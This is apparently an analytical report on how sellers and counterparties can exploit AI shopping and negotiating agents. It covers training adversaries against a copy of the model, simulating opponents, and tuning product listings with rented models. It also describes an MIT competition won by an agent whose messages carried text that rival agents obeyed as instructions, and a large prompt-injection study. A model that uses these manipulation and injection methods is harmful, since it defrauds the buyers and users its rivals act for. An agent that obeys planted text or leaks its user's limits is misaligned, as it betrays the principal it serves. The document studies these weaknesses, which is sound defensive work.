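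The attacking program beat KataGo by exploiting one blind spot, although human amateurs could easily beat the program itself. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo did not react until it was too late to save the stones. A human expert could learn the trick and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

The attacker had learned a lot about KataGo but little about Go in general. Playing millions of games against itself had made KataGo superhuman but had not removed the blind spot.

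Such an attack is harder in bargaining than in Go. The Go attacker had an exact copy of its victim, while a counterparty has to guess the deployed agent's instructions. A negotiating agent can also walk away from an opponent who behaves strangely, which KataGo could not do.

### General skill or knowledge of one opponent

A buyer that beats the seller it trained against may have learned that seller's habits, as the Go attacker did, or it may have learned to bargain in general. Liu and colleagues tested their trained buyer against a seller not used in its training, GPT-5.4 with high reasoning. The trained buyer scored 0.408, while a GPT-5.4 buyer scored 0.182 against the same seller.

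Liu and colleagues give 0.408 both as the average score and as the buyer's share of the surplus in completed deals. The two cannot be equal, because the buyer reached a deal only 75% of the time and failed talks score zero. The same problem affects the 0.182, where the deal rate was 91.4%. If both figures describe completed deals only, the average scores would be about 0.31 and 0.17. Either way, the trained buyer did around twice as well as GPT-5.4.

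The trained buyer's advantage over GPT-5.4 shrank against a new seller when measured as a difference, but not as a ratio. It led by 0.364 against the seller it trained with and by 0.226 against the new one, a drop of almost 40%. But the new seller was harder for everyone, and GPT-5.4 also did much worse against it. The ratio of the trained buyer's score to GPT-5.4's rose slightly, from 1.9 to 2.2. The buyer clearly learned something useful against sellers in general, but we can't tell from these figures how much it also learned about the particular seller it trained with.

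The tactic suggests general negotiating skill. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a much smaller Qwen3 model, with 4 billion weights, on six negotiation tasks. In a shopping task adapted from Microsoft's benchmark, the untrained buyer's first offer averaged 96% of its private limit, and 62% of its opening messages revealed that limit or its budget. After training, its first offer averaged 36% of the limit, and it almost never revealed the limit. Bergemann and colleagues found the same pattern without any training, in 15,000 negotiations among five leading models. The most successful model made aggressive opening offers and then conceded enough to close the deal. All three groups arrived at tactics that a negotiation textbook could recommend, namely opening far from one's limit, keeping it secret and conceding slowly.

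Hua and colleagues also tested each trained buyer on tasks it had not practised. Training on the shopping task raised the model's score there from 0.174 to 0.838. Training on a different haggling task, based on Craigslist listings, raised the shopping score to 0.491, which is nearly half as large a gain. Training on shopping improved the Craigslist score by about 70% as much as training on Craigslist did. The two tasks differ in their rules, scoring and opponents' behaviour, so the gains that carried over are unlikely to come mainly from learning one opponent's quirks. But the skill was narrow, as training on shopping slightly worsened the model's results when dividing items and made them much worse when negotiating a job offer.

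A counterparty can also get general skill by renting a better model. GPT-5.5 scored 0.985 on the same shopping task without any training for it, so on a $40 surplus, practice could add at most 60 cents. The sellers in this version seem easy to beat, since GPT-4.1 scored 0.804 there and close to zero in Microsoft's original. There is more to gain from practice against harder opponents, but a counterparty should still compare its practised tactic with the newest model's score without training, because GPT-5.4, the strongest rival that Liu and colleagues tested, is no longer a demanding standard.

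Some evidence does suggest that agents learn tactics specific to one opponent. *IB-RL* (2026) describes how agents trained against one frozen partner exploit that partner's habits and do worse when the partner changes. To measure this, the researchers used test partners that shared no weights, instructions or scoring rules with the training systems. They also propose training both sides together, so that neither can rely on a fixed opponent.

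A change of instructions can matter more than a change of model. When Liu and colleagues added a short instruction for their original Qwen3 seller to be stubborn and refuse almost every offer, the trained buyer's score fell from 0.766 to 0.117, far below the 0.408 it earned against a GPT-5.4 seller. It still did better than the other buyers, reaching a deal 40% of the time, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 as the buyer. A counterparty that identifies the right model but misses one line of its instructions could greatly overestimate how well its tactic will work.

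To separate skill from knowledge of one opponent, an experimenter could train two identical buyers for the same number of negotiations, one against model A and the other against model B, and then test both buyers against both models. The results might look like this, with invented figures for the buyer's average gain from a $40 surplus:

| Buyer | Tested against A | Tested against B |
|---|---|---|
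| Untrained | $10 | $10 |
| Trained against A | $30 | $22 |
| Trained against B | $26 | $25 |

Against A, the buyer trained only on B gains $16 more than the untrained buyer, and training on A adds only another $4. Against B, training on A gains the buyer $12, and training on B adds another $3. With results like these, a principal who kept its agent's model secret would save only $3 or $4 per negotiation, because a counterparty could get most of the benefit by practising on a different model. Secrecy would be worth far more if the buyer trained on B gained almost nothing against A.

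Part of the $16 might still come from a weakness that A and B share. Testing the buyers against people, or against a program with fixed rules, would show whether they had learned to bargain with anyone or only with language models. The experimenter should also repeat the test with the same model under different instructions, since the stubborn seller shows how much instructions can matter.

### Simulating the opponent between messages

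A counterparty can also do some of its searching during the real negotiation. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* describes a system that does this for agents that meet repeatedly. A language model plays the opponent, guided by the record of earlier negotiations. The system simulates the rest of the negotiation for each of five draft messages and sends the one that led to the best result.

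The researchers tested this on a sale in which the seller's cost was $43 and the buyer's budget was $63. Simulation raised Qwen3's average result by about 10 points on the paper's scale when Qwen3 was buying and 19 when it was selling. Claude Sonnet 4 gained only about 3 points in each role. A simpler version, in which a model read the record and picked a draft without playing it out, usually gained less. Even with four drafts instead of five, simulation used about 11 times as many tokens as an ordinary negotiation with Gemini.

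The researchers also tested whether agents improve without this help. They had two Gemini 2.5 Flash agents negotiate 20 times in a row, and both could see the full record of past deals. In most cases, an agent's results in the last five negotiations were close to those in the first five. Remembering past deals may therefore not be enough to stop a tactic from working again.

Work by Hua and colleagues suggests why simulation helps. They measured how well models could infer what the other side wanted and how well they could predict its next move. Models that predicted the next move more accurately tended to negotiate better, while a better grasp of the other side's wishes made little difference. This fits the earlier finding that agents gained little from knowing the other side's priorities or price limit. A seller needs to know how the agent will answer an offer of $90, and can find out directly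 by trying that offer on a rented copy of the model.

The counterparty could next have a rented copy play the opponent in these simulations. It would then already have a good imitation of the opponent in the first negotiation, and could improve it with the record of each real negotiation. The simulation study does not test this. When both sides ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the researchers had the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite simulate the opponent because they were concerned about bias when a model simulates itself.

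They did prove a result about imperfect imitations that also applies to a rented copy. The error at each of the opponent's turns is the largest difference, over all sets of possible replies, between the copy's probability of giving a reply in that set and the real agent's. If the negotiator's payoff runs from 0 to 1, the predicted payoff of any strategy is wrong by at most the sum of these errors. With an error of 0.04 at each of five turns, the prediction could be off by up to 0.20, or $8 on a $40 surplus.

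A seller who picks the tactic with the best prediction could earn up to $16 less than the best tactic would bring, because the copy's prediction might be $8 too high for the chosen tactic and $8 too low for the best one. The loss would usually be much smaller, but even a copy that is 96% right at every turn does not guarantee a good choice of tactic.

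## Tuning product listings to the model that does the buying

Most shops post a price instead of haggling. Testing a listing on a copy of the buying agent's model is simpler than rehearsing a negotiation, because the agent makes a single choice between products and the copy's errors can't add up over several turns. The seller also has less to guess because it can use its rivals' exact listings in the test, although it still doesn't know what the customer told the agent to look for.

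### Testing a listing on a rented copy

The seller puts its desk lamp listing on a page with, say, seven rivals, tells the rented copy to buy a desk lamp, and records which one it picks. It repeats this several hundred times, shuffling the listings each time because agents pick from some positions on a page more often than others. The listing's baseline share is the fraction of runs in which the copy picks it. The seller then changes one thing, such as the opening line of the description, and runs the same pages again. If the share rises by more than chance would explain, the seller keeps the change and tries another.

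Testing listings costs much less than practising negotiations. If the page and instructions take up 2,000 tokens and the model writes 500 tokens before choosing, one run on GPT-6 Sol costs $0.009. Testing 50 versions of a description, with 400 runs each, costs $180.

Small improvements are hard to detect, however. If the seller's copy of the model picks a product in 20% of 200 runs, the share must rise by about eight percentage points in 200 runs with the revised listing before the seller can rule out chance at the usual 5% level. With 2,000 runs of each version, a rise of 2.5 points is enough.

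Some companies already sell related measurements. Landymore mentions Evertune, a start-up that tracks how AI models portray brands.

### Positions and badges in a mock shop

Allouah and colleagues built a mock shop to measure what sways a shopping agent. Each page showed eight products of one kind. The researchers shuffled the products' positions, varied their prices, ratings and review counts, and added badges at random. Because the badges were random, if an agent picked products with a certain badge more often, the badge was the cause and not a hidden difference in quality. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each made between 3,700 and 4,000 choices.

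The researchers fitted a standard model of choice, in which each product has a score U and an agent picks it with a probability proportional to e^U. If a product's chance of selection is p and a badge adds β to its score, the new chance is

p·e^β / (1 − p + p·e^β)

The shop's "Overall Pick" badge raises a product's chance of being bought from 10% to 24.3% with Claude Sonnet 4, 19.9% with GPT-4.1, and 42.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. For Claude, the badge's coefficient (β) was 1.06, which multiplies the odds by e^1.06, or about 2.89, so the new chance is 0.289 / (0.9 + 0.289). A "Sponsored" badge, which marks paid placement, lowers a 10% chance to between 7.9% and 8.9%. A low-stock label had no clear effect on Claude or GPT-4.1 and made Gemini slightly less likely to buy.

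A product's position on the page strongly affected how often the model chose it. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was in the second or third column of the top row. Moving it to the top left corner, the first place on the page, produced only half of that increase.

The fitted scores also show how much more a seller could charge for an improved listing without losing sales. If β is the effect of the improvement and γ is the effect of the logarithm of price, the seller can multiply the price by e^(β/|γ|). For Claude and the Overall Pick badge, that is e^(1.06/1.62), or 1.92, which means a price 92% higher. The table gives the price increase that would cancel out each improvement:

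| Improvement | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the second row to the first | about 100% | about 100% | 17% |
| Overall Pick badge | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | about a third | 67% | about a quarter |
| Twice as many reviews | 19% | 37% | 17% |

The effects go in the same direction for all three models but differ in size, so a seller who tests on GPT-4.1 would overestimate how much the first row helps with Gemini. The shop controls positions and badges, and customers provide the ratings and reviews. A seller can buy a better position through advertising, and with Claude and GPT-4.1 the gain would probably outweigh the small penalty for the Sponsored badge. Otherwise, the seller can change only the price and the text. With any of the three models, a 10% price cut would raise a 10% chance of selection to only about 12%.

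These agents had an easier task than a real shopper. They saw one page, read no reviews, and named a product instead of clicking through to buy it. The models are also old now. A later poster by the same researchers features Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, and describes the same general pattern. Shop endorsements help, sponsored tags hurt, and the effect of position varies by model.

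### Rewriting one description

Allouah and colleagues also tried a single round of the loop. They ran 200 trials for each type of product and agent, then picked one of the products the agent had bought at least once. They gave a second model, such as GPT-4.1, a screenshot of the page, the chosen product's features and every product's share of purchases, and asked it to rewrite the chosen product's description to appeal to the agent. They did not allow it to invent features or add irrelevant keywords. They then put the new description on the page and repeated the 200 trials with the same product arrangements.

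The product's share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The standard errors were about 1.3 points, so the gain with Claude is barely statistically significant. The change was not significant in three quarters of the combinations of product type and agent, but it was often large in the rest. A new description raised a mousepad's share by 21.8 points with GPT-4.1 and a phone cover's share by 23.6 points with Gemini.

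Luck probably inflates these largest gains, but 200 trials would also miss many real gains of three or four points. These results also come from one attempt at each description, while a seller could make fifty. The average gain of 5.6 points suggests that the method works, but it doesn't show how far repeated editing could raise a listing's share.

The same phone cover gained 9.0 points with Claude when its description was rewritten for that agent. The researchers do not report how a description written for one agent performed with the other two. A seller that can't tell which agent is visiting would need to know this.

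### What a sentence is worth in money

The share of choices a listing wins is a poor measure of its strongest features, because a seller cannot tell which of two sentences is stronger if each wins 98% of choices. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) solve this with price-equivalent auditing, which means raising the product's price until the agent stops preferring it. They use "cue" to mean any feature of a listing that may influence the agent, such as the sentence "Only a few left in stock."

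In each trial, an agent chooses between two products with the same rating, number of ratings and specifications. One product has the cue. Its price is the same as the other's at first, and then rises in steps to 26% more. The researchers put the cue on each product, and in each position, equally often. Let S(g) be the share of trials in which the agent picks the product with the cue when it costs a fraction g more. The cue's price-equivalent is the smallest price premium at which the agent picks that product no more than half the time:

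PE = min { g : S(g) ≤ 1/2 }

Suppose, for illustration, that two pairs of headphones cost $100 and a cue gives these results:

| Price with the cue | Share of choices | Seller's average profit if each pair costs $60 |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 98% | $39.20 |
| $104 | 90% | $39.60 |
| $108 | 62% | $29.76 |
| $112 | 46% | $23.92 |

The share falls to 50% three quarters of the way between $108 and $112, so the price-equivalent is 11%, or $11. The seller should still charge less than $111, because it would earn $25.50 per customer at that price and $39.60 at $104. Without the cue, it would win half the choices at $100 and earn $20. In this example, the seller gains mainly by taking its rival's sales and hardly at all by raising its price.

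Buecheler and colleagues ran 113,472 trials on seven models, using headphones and coffee machines as the products. Six of the cue conditions won at least 95% of choices when prices were equal, but their price-equivalents ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. Choices alone would make a cue worth $1.60 on a $100 product look about as good as one worth $21.40. The two measures could even rank cues in opposite orders. One cue described a product with "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and its rival with "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". It won fewer choices at equal prices than the scarcity warning did, but offset a larger difference in price.

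The method can fail with an agent that always picks the product it sees first. Such an agent picks the product with the cue in exactly half the trials at every price, so its price-equivalent is zero, the same result as for an agent that compared the products and ignored the cue. One small model, Llama-3.1-8B, depended so heavily on position that the researchers left it out of their comparisons between models.

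The strong and weak cues differed between models, and the same pattern appeared in the second product category. The researchers also tested Jev, which outputs the probability of each choice instead of writing text. It resisted most cues but responded to the strongest claims of popularity. A seller therefore cannot assume that the sentence that works best on one model will work best on another, even if both respond to popularity.

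The agents could answer only "Left" or "Right", and most of the models were older ones such as GPT-4o. An agent that reasons before choosing might give such sentences less weight. The products also differed only in the cue and price, so the agents had little else to weigh against a small price difference. This may be one reason the largest price-equivalents here are around 20%, while the Overall Pick badge in the mock shop was worth at least 65%. Another is that the shop awards that badge, whereas a seller writes its own sentences.

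### Useful information and manipulation

A change to a listing can make the agent select the product more often by informing the agent or by misleading it. If a seller adds the missing height of a desk lamp, the agent may choose the lamp because it fits under the customer's shelf. If the seller adds a false claim that 10,000 people bought the lamp, the agent may select it just as often. Both changes would pass the testing loop, because it measures how often the agent selects the lamp, not whether the lamp suits the customer.

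For some cues, Buecheler and colleagues separate the effect of wording from the effect of information. "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" state the same fact, so the preference for one over the other comes from the wording alone. "Chosen by over 10,000 customers" is harder to classify because, if true, it is some evidence of quality, and an agent would be right to give it some weight. Its price-equivalent includes both that reasonable response and any overreaction.

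A more general check is to give the agent all the relevant facts about every product and see whether it still chooses the same one. An edit that helps only when the agent lacks those facts may be supplying useful information or exploiting what rivals left out. If an edit makes the agent choose a worse product even when it has all the facts, the edit is clearly manipulative.

Sellers can also influence an agent through what they make hard to find. Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University studied this with eight language models in an artificial shop called Tool-Lab, as reported by Nordqvist (2026), in *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly*. The models chose between coffee products but had to request each detail separately. In some sessions, each request carried a simulated cost of $10. The table shows how often the models chose the product with the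 lowest price per unit of weight:

| Goal given to the model | Free requests | $10 per request |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 89% | 29% |
| Lowest price for the weight | 94% | 83% |

When the goal was vague and requests were costly, the models often didn't ask for the package's weight or for the cents, which the shop listed separately from the dollars. Even when the researchers then showed the whole price in one field, the models could still skip the weight. For example, a 12-ounce bag of coffee at $12 costs $1.00 an ounce, and a 16-ounce bag at $14 costs about 88 cents an ounce. An agent that checks only the price will buy the smaller bag and pay more per ounce.

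A seller of the larger bag can gain by putting the price per ounce in the title, which also helps the customer, while a seller of the smaller bag can gain by moving the weight to a page the agent is unlikely to open. Commercial assistants do not charge shoppers $10 to look at a detail, so 29% is not an estimate of how they perform in real shops. But an agent's operator pays for every extra page the model reads, so the operator has a reason to limit how much the agent checks.

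Outright fabrication sometimes works too. In a test described in *AI Shoppers Bought An Obviously Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026), nine models made 6,156 Christmas shopping trips and bought the fake deal on 37% of them. Claude Opus was the only model that never bought it. If each model made the same number of trips, the other eight bought the fake deal about 42% of the time, and Claude Opus made no such purchase in 684 trips, so its true rate on this test was very probably below 0.5%.

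A fake deal that attracts many other models gains a dishonest seller nothing from Claude Opus, so the seller has a strong reason to identify the visiting agent. Opus may not resist a less obvious fake, though, and a seller could use the testing loop to look for one.

### Are models easier to exploit than people?

Affonso (2026) argues in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* that the biases of AI shoppers are much easier to exploit than human ones. People have different weaknesses, so a sales pitch that works on one customer can fail on another. But an AI model responds to the same input in the same biased way across millions of purchases, which gives sellers "a single predictable target".

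Testing is cheaper when customers all use the same model, because a seller can run one copy instead of recruiting many people for an experiment. But this uniformity does not automatically make a single listing more profitable. A sentence that raises every customer's chance of buying by 10 percentage points earns the same on average as one that raises it by 20 points for half the customers and does nothing to the rest. Variety protects customers mainly when a sentence that attracts some of them puts others off. If the second sentence lowered the other half's chance by 10 points, its average gain would fall to 5 points.

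The size of the bias matters as well as its uniformity, and experiments on size support Affonso's view that agents are the easier target. The *ABxLab* system changes web pages before an agent sees them. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) describes agents browsing an online test shop until they put a product in the cart or reached ten actions. The MIT Media Lab has used the system to test 17 models in over 80,000 experiments that varied prices, ratings and psychological nudges, and found the agents far more susceptible than people. This compares average effects on agents and people, so it doesn't show that agents respond more uniformly than people do.

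The evidence that models behave alike is weaker. In the mock shop, the value of the first row varied widely between models, and an update could change which row a model preferred. Latent Space found that all the frontier models it surveyed shared a dominant first choice of product in just 28 of 161 categories. Affonso's argument holds better for one version of one model than for AI shoppers in general.

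Affonso's own simulation does not test the claim about uniformity. It contains six sellers, a shopping platform and a single AI buyer, which is a formula with fixed biases instead of a language model. The buyer gives each product the score

U = αq − βp + B

where q is the product's quality, p is its price, α and β are the weights on each, and B adds up the effects of position, badges, manipulative descriptions and decoys. The main experiments have no varied group of human buyers for comparison, so they show what may happen if a uniform bias exists, and not whether it is easier to exploit.

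What they do show is how sellers and a platform can harm customers without any agreement between them, which Affonso calls vertical tacit collusion. The sellers learn by trial and error how aggressively to write their descriptions and how much to bid for a good position. The platform learns how much weight to give those bids in its ranking. The table gives the consumer surplus, defined as the quality of the product bought minus its price:

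| Who learns to exploit the buyer | Consumer surplus | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.303 | none |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Sellers and platform | 0.191 | −37.1% |

When both sides learned, customers lost more than twice the 17.4% they would have lost if the separate effects had added up, because the platform sold the positions where manipulative descriptions worked best. Customers lost 29.4% with only position bias switched on, and gained 10.3% with only the bias towards manipulative descriptions.

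In the simulation, customers gain when sellers learn to manipulate the AI buyer. Sellers of better products earn higher margins and can spend more on their descriptions, so the most heavily edited listing tends to be for a good product, as long as the platform ranks by quality. But tuning a listing against a rented copy of the model may cost only a few hundred dollars, which sellers of poor products can also afford. Customers could then lose the benefit, because a polished description would no longer indicate a better product.

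The result also depends on how much weight the platform gives sellers' bids when it ranks products. When Affonso fixed that weight at two thirds or less, the sellers' learning still helped customers, but when the platform ranked entirely by bids, it reduced customers' surplus by 69.2%. Affonso tested no weights in between, so the simulation cannot show where the harm begins.

Sellers may not gain much if they all tune their listings. Allouah and colleagues changed one product's description while its seven rivals stayed the same, and every point of share it gained came from those rivals. Buecheler and colleagues cite earlier research on AI search assistants in which sellers could write pages that promoted their own products and discredited others. As more sellers did so, the assistants recommended every product less often, but a seller who stopped would have lost even more to the rest.

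## How one weakness reaches every user of the model

A seller only has to find a tactic once to use it against every buyer whose agent runs on the same model, so whether the search is worthwhile depends on how many such buyers there are.

### When a search pays for itself

Let C be the cost of finding a tactic and g the average amount it adds to the seller's profit per deal. Let N be the number of deals the seller will negotiate while the tactic still works, and s the share of them in which the buyer's agent runs on the model the seller practised against. The tactic earns sNg in total, so the search pays when

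sNg > C, or s > C / (Ng)

Suppose the search costs $13,000, of which $4,500 pays for 10,000 practice runs on GPT-6 Astra and the rest for staff time. If the tactic adds $6.50 per deal, as in the acceptance-curve example, and the seller negotiates 20,000 deals, the tactic would earn $130,000 (Ng) if it worked on every deal. The search pays for itself if the model runs more than 10% of the buyers' agents. If the model runs half of them, the tactic earns $65,000, or $52,000 after the cost of the search.

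With these figures, the seller needs 2,000 deals with the model's users to recover its costs. A supplier who negotiates 300 such deals a year would need almost seven years, and few models stay in use that long. Even for a large seller, N includes only the deals made before the developer replaces the model or the buyers change their instructions. If the seller makes its 20,000 deals evenly over a year and a new version stops the tactic from working after three months, N is 5,000 and the threshold rises to 40%.

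The formula also assumes that the seller uses the tactic only on the right model. A seller who can't tell the agents apart has to use it on everyone, and may lose money on the rest. If the tactic costs the seller h dollars per deal with agents on other models, the search pays only when

s > (C/N + h) / (g + h)

With h at $2, the threshold rises from 10% to 31%. For a model with half the market, the seller's net gain falls from $52,000 to $32,000, so being able to recognise the model is worth $20,000 to this seller.

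A firm with too few deals to justify the search can buy the tactic from someone else. Imagine twenty suppliers who each negotiate 1,000 deals, half of them with users of the model. Each would gain $3,250 from the tactic, so none would spend $13,000 to find it. But a consultant could find it and sell it to all twenty for $1,500 each. The consultant would earn $17,000 after paying for the search, and each supplier would keep $1,750. In the formula, N becomes the total number of deals the consultant's clients negotiate.

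Companies of this kind already serve sellers who want shopping agents to pick their products. Moore and Moore (2026) tested several agents with The Prompting Company, whose customers include Nvidia, Google, Cloudflare and Snapchat, for *Welcome to the B2A Economy*, an article from the venture-capital firm a16z. Their tests measured which products agents choose, not how agents haggle, but in both cases a company can spread the cost of one set of tests across all its clients.

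Unlike shops that tune their listings, suppliers who haggle take money from buyers rather than from each other, so twenty of them can use the same tactic without making it less effective for one another. But the more suppliers use it, the sooner a buyer or the developer is likely to notice, which reduces how long it works and lowers N.

### From scattered losses to simultaneous ones

A seller can study human buyers too, but has to start again with each one. One purchasing manager may give way near the end of the quarter, while another may dislike silences. If learning a manager's habits takes $50 of a salesperson's time and the manager signs two deals a year, the knowledge has to add more than $25 to each deal to pay for itself within the year. In the example above, the search costs $1.30 for each deal with the model's users.

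Human and AI negotiators differ in degree here. Anchoring also works on people, and negotiation courses teach tactics that work on most of them. But nobody can privately test a tactic 400 times on a purchasing manager, as they can on a public model.

When buyers share a weakness, their losses also tend to come at the same time. Suppose 10,000 buyers each face a 1% chance per year that sellers discover a weakness in their agent, which would cost each affected buyer $2,000. If every agent has a different weakness, about 100 buyers lose money in a typical year, almost always between 70 and 130, and the total is around $200,000. If all the agents share one weakness, nobody loses anything in 99 years out of 100, and in the remaining year all 10,000 buyers lose a total of $20 million. Each buyer's risk and the average annual loss are the same in both cases, but the difference would be large for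 an insurer or the model's developer.

In practice, the average loss would probably not stay the same. At $6.50 a deal, a quirk that affects one buyer with 20 deals a year is worth $130 a year to a seller, so no seller would spend $13,000 looking for it. Sellers are more likely to search for a weakness that many buyers share.

Losses can also be harder to notice when many firms suffer them at once. A buyer that suspects it is overpaying might compare its prices with those of similar firms, but if their agents run on the same model and face the same tactic, those firms are overpaying too, and the comparison may not reveal the problem.

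*AI Agent Traps*, a Google DeepMind paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, uses the term "systemic traps" for inputs planted to make many agents fail together. It attributes the danger partly to similarities among current models, since agents with similar training data or designs are likely to react to the same signal in the same way. In a congestion trap, for instance, a planted signal sends many agents after the same scarce goods at once. In a cascade, each agent's reaction becomes a signal for the next. The Decoder's article *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"* gives the example of a fake financial report that sets off a wave of automated selling.

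The trap closest to bargaining is what Franklin and colleagues call tacit collusion. An attacker plants a signal, such as a manipulated demand index, that competing pricing agents can follow to raise their prices together without communicating.

A tactic that works on one model does less damage than a cascade because the negotiations are separate, so one buyer's loss does not increase another's. If a thousand buyers lose $10.50 each, the total is $10,500.

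The evidence for systemic traps comes largely from other kinds of software. Franklin and colleagues cite the "flash crash" of 2010, in which high-speed trading programs amplified a single large sell order, and research on pricing algorithms that learned to keep prices high without communicating. The paper describes systemic traps as more theoretical than traps such as hidden instructions on web pages. But Franklin wrote on X that researchers had demonstrated every type of trap, The Decoder reports.

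### A competition in which every agent ran on one model

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes an MIT competition that is the closest experiment to a real market with a shared model. Its 253 entrants, from more than 50 countries, wrote instructions for negotiating agents. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, so entrants could practise against the same model their rivals would use.

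The entrants practised in a "sandbox", where they could set agents with different instructions against each other in the sale of a used lamp. The organisers then tested the agents on a sale the entrants had not seen, of a used table. After getting their results, the entrants had five days with an improved sandbox that added a lease between a landlord and a tenant. In the final, every agent negotiated with every other agent over a chair, a lease and a job offer. The competition included about 120,000 negotiations in total.

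The agent that claimed the most value did so by exploiting a technical weakness in its opponents. Its messages contained text that the other agents treated as instructions, which led them to reveal what they were prepared to offer. It then pressured them whenever they proposed anything worse. Its author reported working for a company that provides AI negotiation software to large corporations.

This agent succeeded against rivals whose instructions its author had not seen. That is encouraging for a counterparty, since a change of instructions can ruin a tactic, as it did when the trained buyer met a stubborn seller. Other changes do less damage. When Liu and colleagues told their seller to insult and threaten the buyer, their trained buyer still got more than three times as much of the surplus as the most capable reasoning models. The winning agent's rank in the MIT competition was also unlikely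 to be luck, because each agent played 200 negotiations, and the organisers had estimated from earlier results that 100 to 200 were usually enough to produce the same winner at least 95% of the time.

However, the agents shared standard instructions as well as a model. The organisers combined these instructions with each entrant's text, telling every agent, for example, that it could walk away. The winning tactic may have worked partly because of this common text or the common message format. Real buyers write their own instructions and use different software. The organisers could check this by rerunning the final with several versions of the standard instructions to see whether the same agent still came first.

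The competition also can't provide a value for g, because Vaccaro and colleagues report the agent's rank but not how much extra money it made, and they had no comparison group of entrants who skipped the sandbox. GPT-4o-mini is also a small model from 2024, and many later models resist this kind of attack much better.

After each negotiation, the agents rated how satisfied they were with it. The agent that used this tactic claimed the most value but finished in the bottom 4% on these ratings, which counted towards the overall result. The overall winner was a different agent, instructed to prepare thoroughly by working out its goals, its price limits and what the other side was likely to want before it made an offer. It closed 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed and the 97th for its opponents' satisfaction. A seller may therefore get much of the tactic's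 benefit from ordinary good preparation, although the rankings don't show how much money separated the two agents.

Some simple differences in style also had consistent effects. Agents with warmer instructions closed more deals but got less from each, and more dominant agents got more from the deals they closed. A seller could use these results without attacking the other side's software.

### Whether a second model makes buyers safer

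If buyers use several different models, a seller has to search several times, unless a tactic found on one model also works on the others. The table gives the seller's profit when buyers divide evenly among a number of models, using the earlier figures of 20,000 deals, a gain of $6.50 per deal and a cost of $13,000 per search. The seller can tell the models apart and searches each one separately if the search is profitable.

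| Number of models | No transfer | Tactic keeps half its value on other models | Full transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $117,000 | $117,000 | $117,000 |
| 2 | $104,000 | $104,000 | $117,000 |
| 5 | $65,000 | $65,000 | $117,000 |
| 10 | $0 | $58,500 | $117,000 |

If a tactic has no value on models other than the one it was tested on, going from one model to two lowers the seller's profit by only 11%, and eliminating the profit takes ten models. A seller with ten times as many deals would still profit with up to a hundred models. If a tactic keeps half its value on other models, the seller earns more than $50,000 however many models there are.

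The largest measurement of transfer concerns hidden instructions, not bargaining. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people tried to plant instructions in emails, web pages and code that an agent would read. They made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate was about 1 in 200 on Claude Opus 4.5 and about 1 in 12 on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

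The researchers then ran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked 44% to 81% of the time on the others. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the most vulnerable, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they worked 25% to 64% of the time on weaker models.

An attack often fails when repeated, even on the model it first beat. For the Claude and GPT models, attacks worked on at least half of the repeat tries, so a transfer rate of 44% to 81% is not far from what the attacker could expect on the original model. But only 44 of the attacks came from Opus 4.5. People in the competition could also adapt an attack that worked on one model to another, which makes transfer look more common than it would be for tactics found on a single model.

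If bargaining tactics behave the same way, a counterparty should practise against the most resistant model it can rent. The search would cost more, but the tactic would probably also work on weaker models, so s would be close to the whole market. Bargaining tactics may behave differently, though, because developers train models specifically to ignore hidden instructions, and a trick that gets past strong training is likely to get past weak training too. There is less evidence that developers train models to resist a high opening price.

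*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) offers more direct evidence on bargaining. Seventeen open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, acted for users in situations such as refund disputes, medical bills and second-hand sales. The other side was a program with fixed rules that played each situation seven times, once cooperatively and six times with a particular tactic. An agent succeeded if it reached the right outcome without exceeding its authority or revealing confidential information. Success rates ranged from 6% to 75% across the models, with an average of 38% against the cooperative version.

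Opening with a very low offer and conceding slowly reduced the average success rate by 7 percentage points and hurt 16 of the 17 models. A seller who uses the equivalent high opening needs to know little about which model it faces. Sensitivity to opening prices is probably the most widely shared known weakness, since it also appeared in Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek models in earlier experiments. Stonewalling, such as falsely claiming that an offer was final, lowered the average success rate by 9 points but hurt only 12 models. False deadlines and invented legal limits made no clear difference on average.

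The models differed most in how often they revealed their user's price limit. The rate ranged from 2% for Gemma-4-26B and one very small Qwen model to 80% for Nemotron-3.5. Asking for the limit would therefore work well on some models and hardly at all on others. The test included no leading commercial models, and each model played each scenario only once.

### How often models make the same mistakes

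Researchers have measured similarity between models more thoroughly on exam questions than in negotiations. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of over 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%.

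Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies. Buyers who each choose the best model available may therefore get less variety than they would expect from the number of developers.

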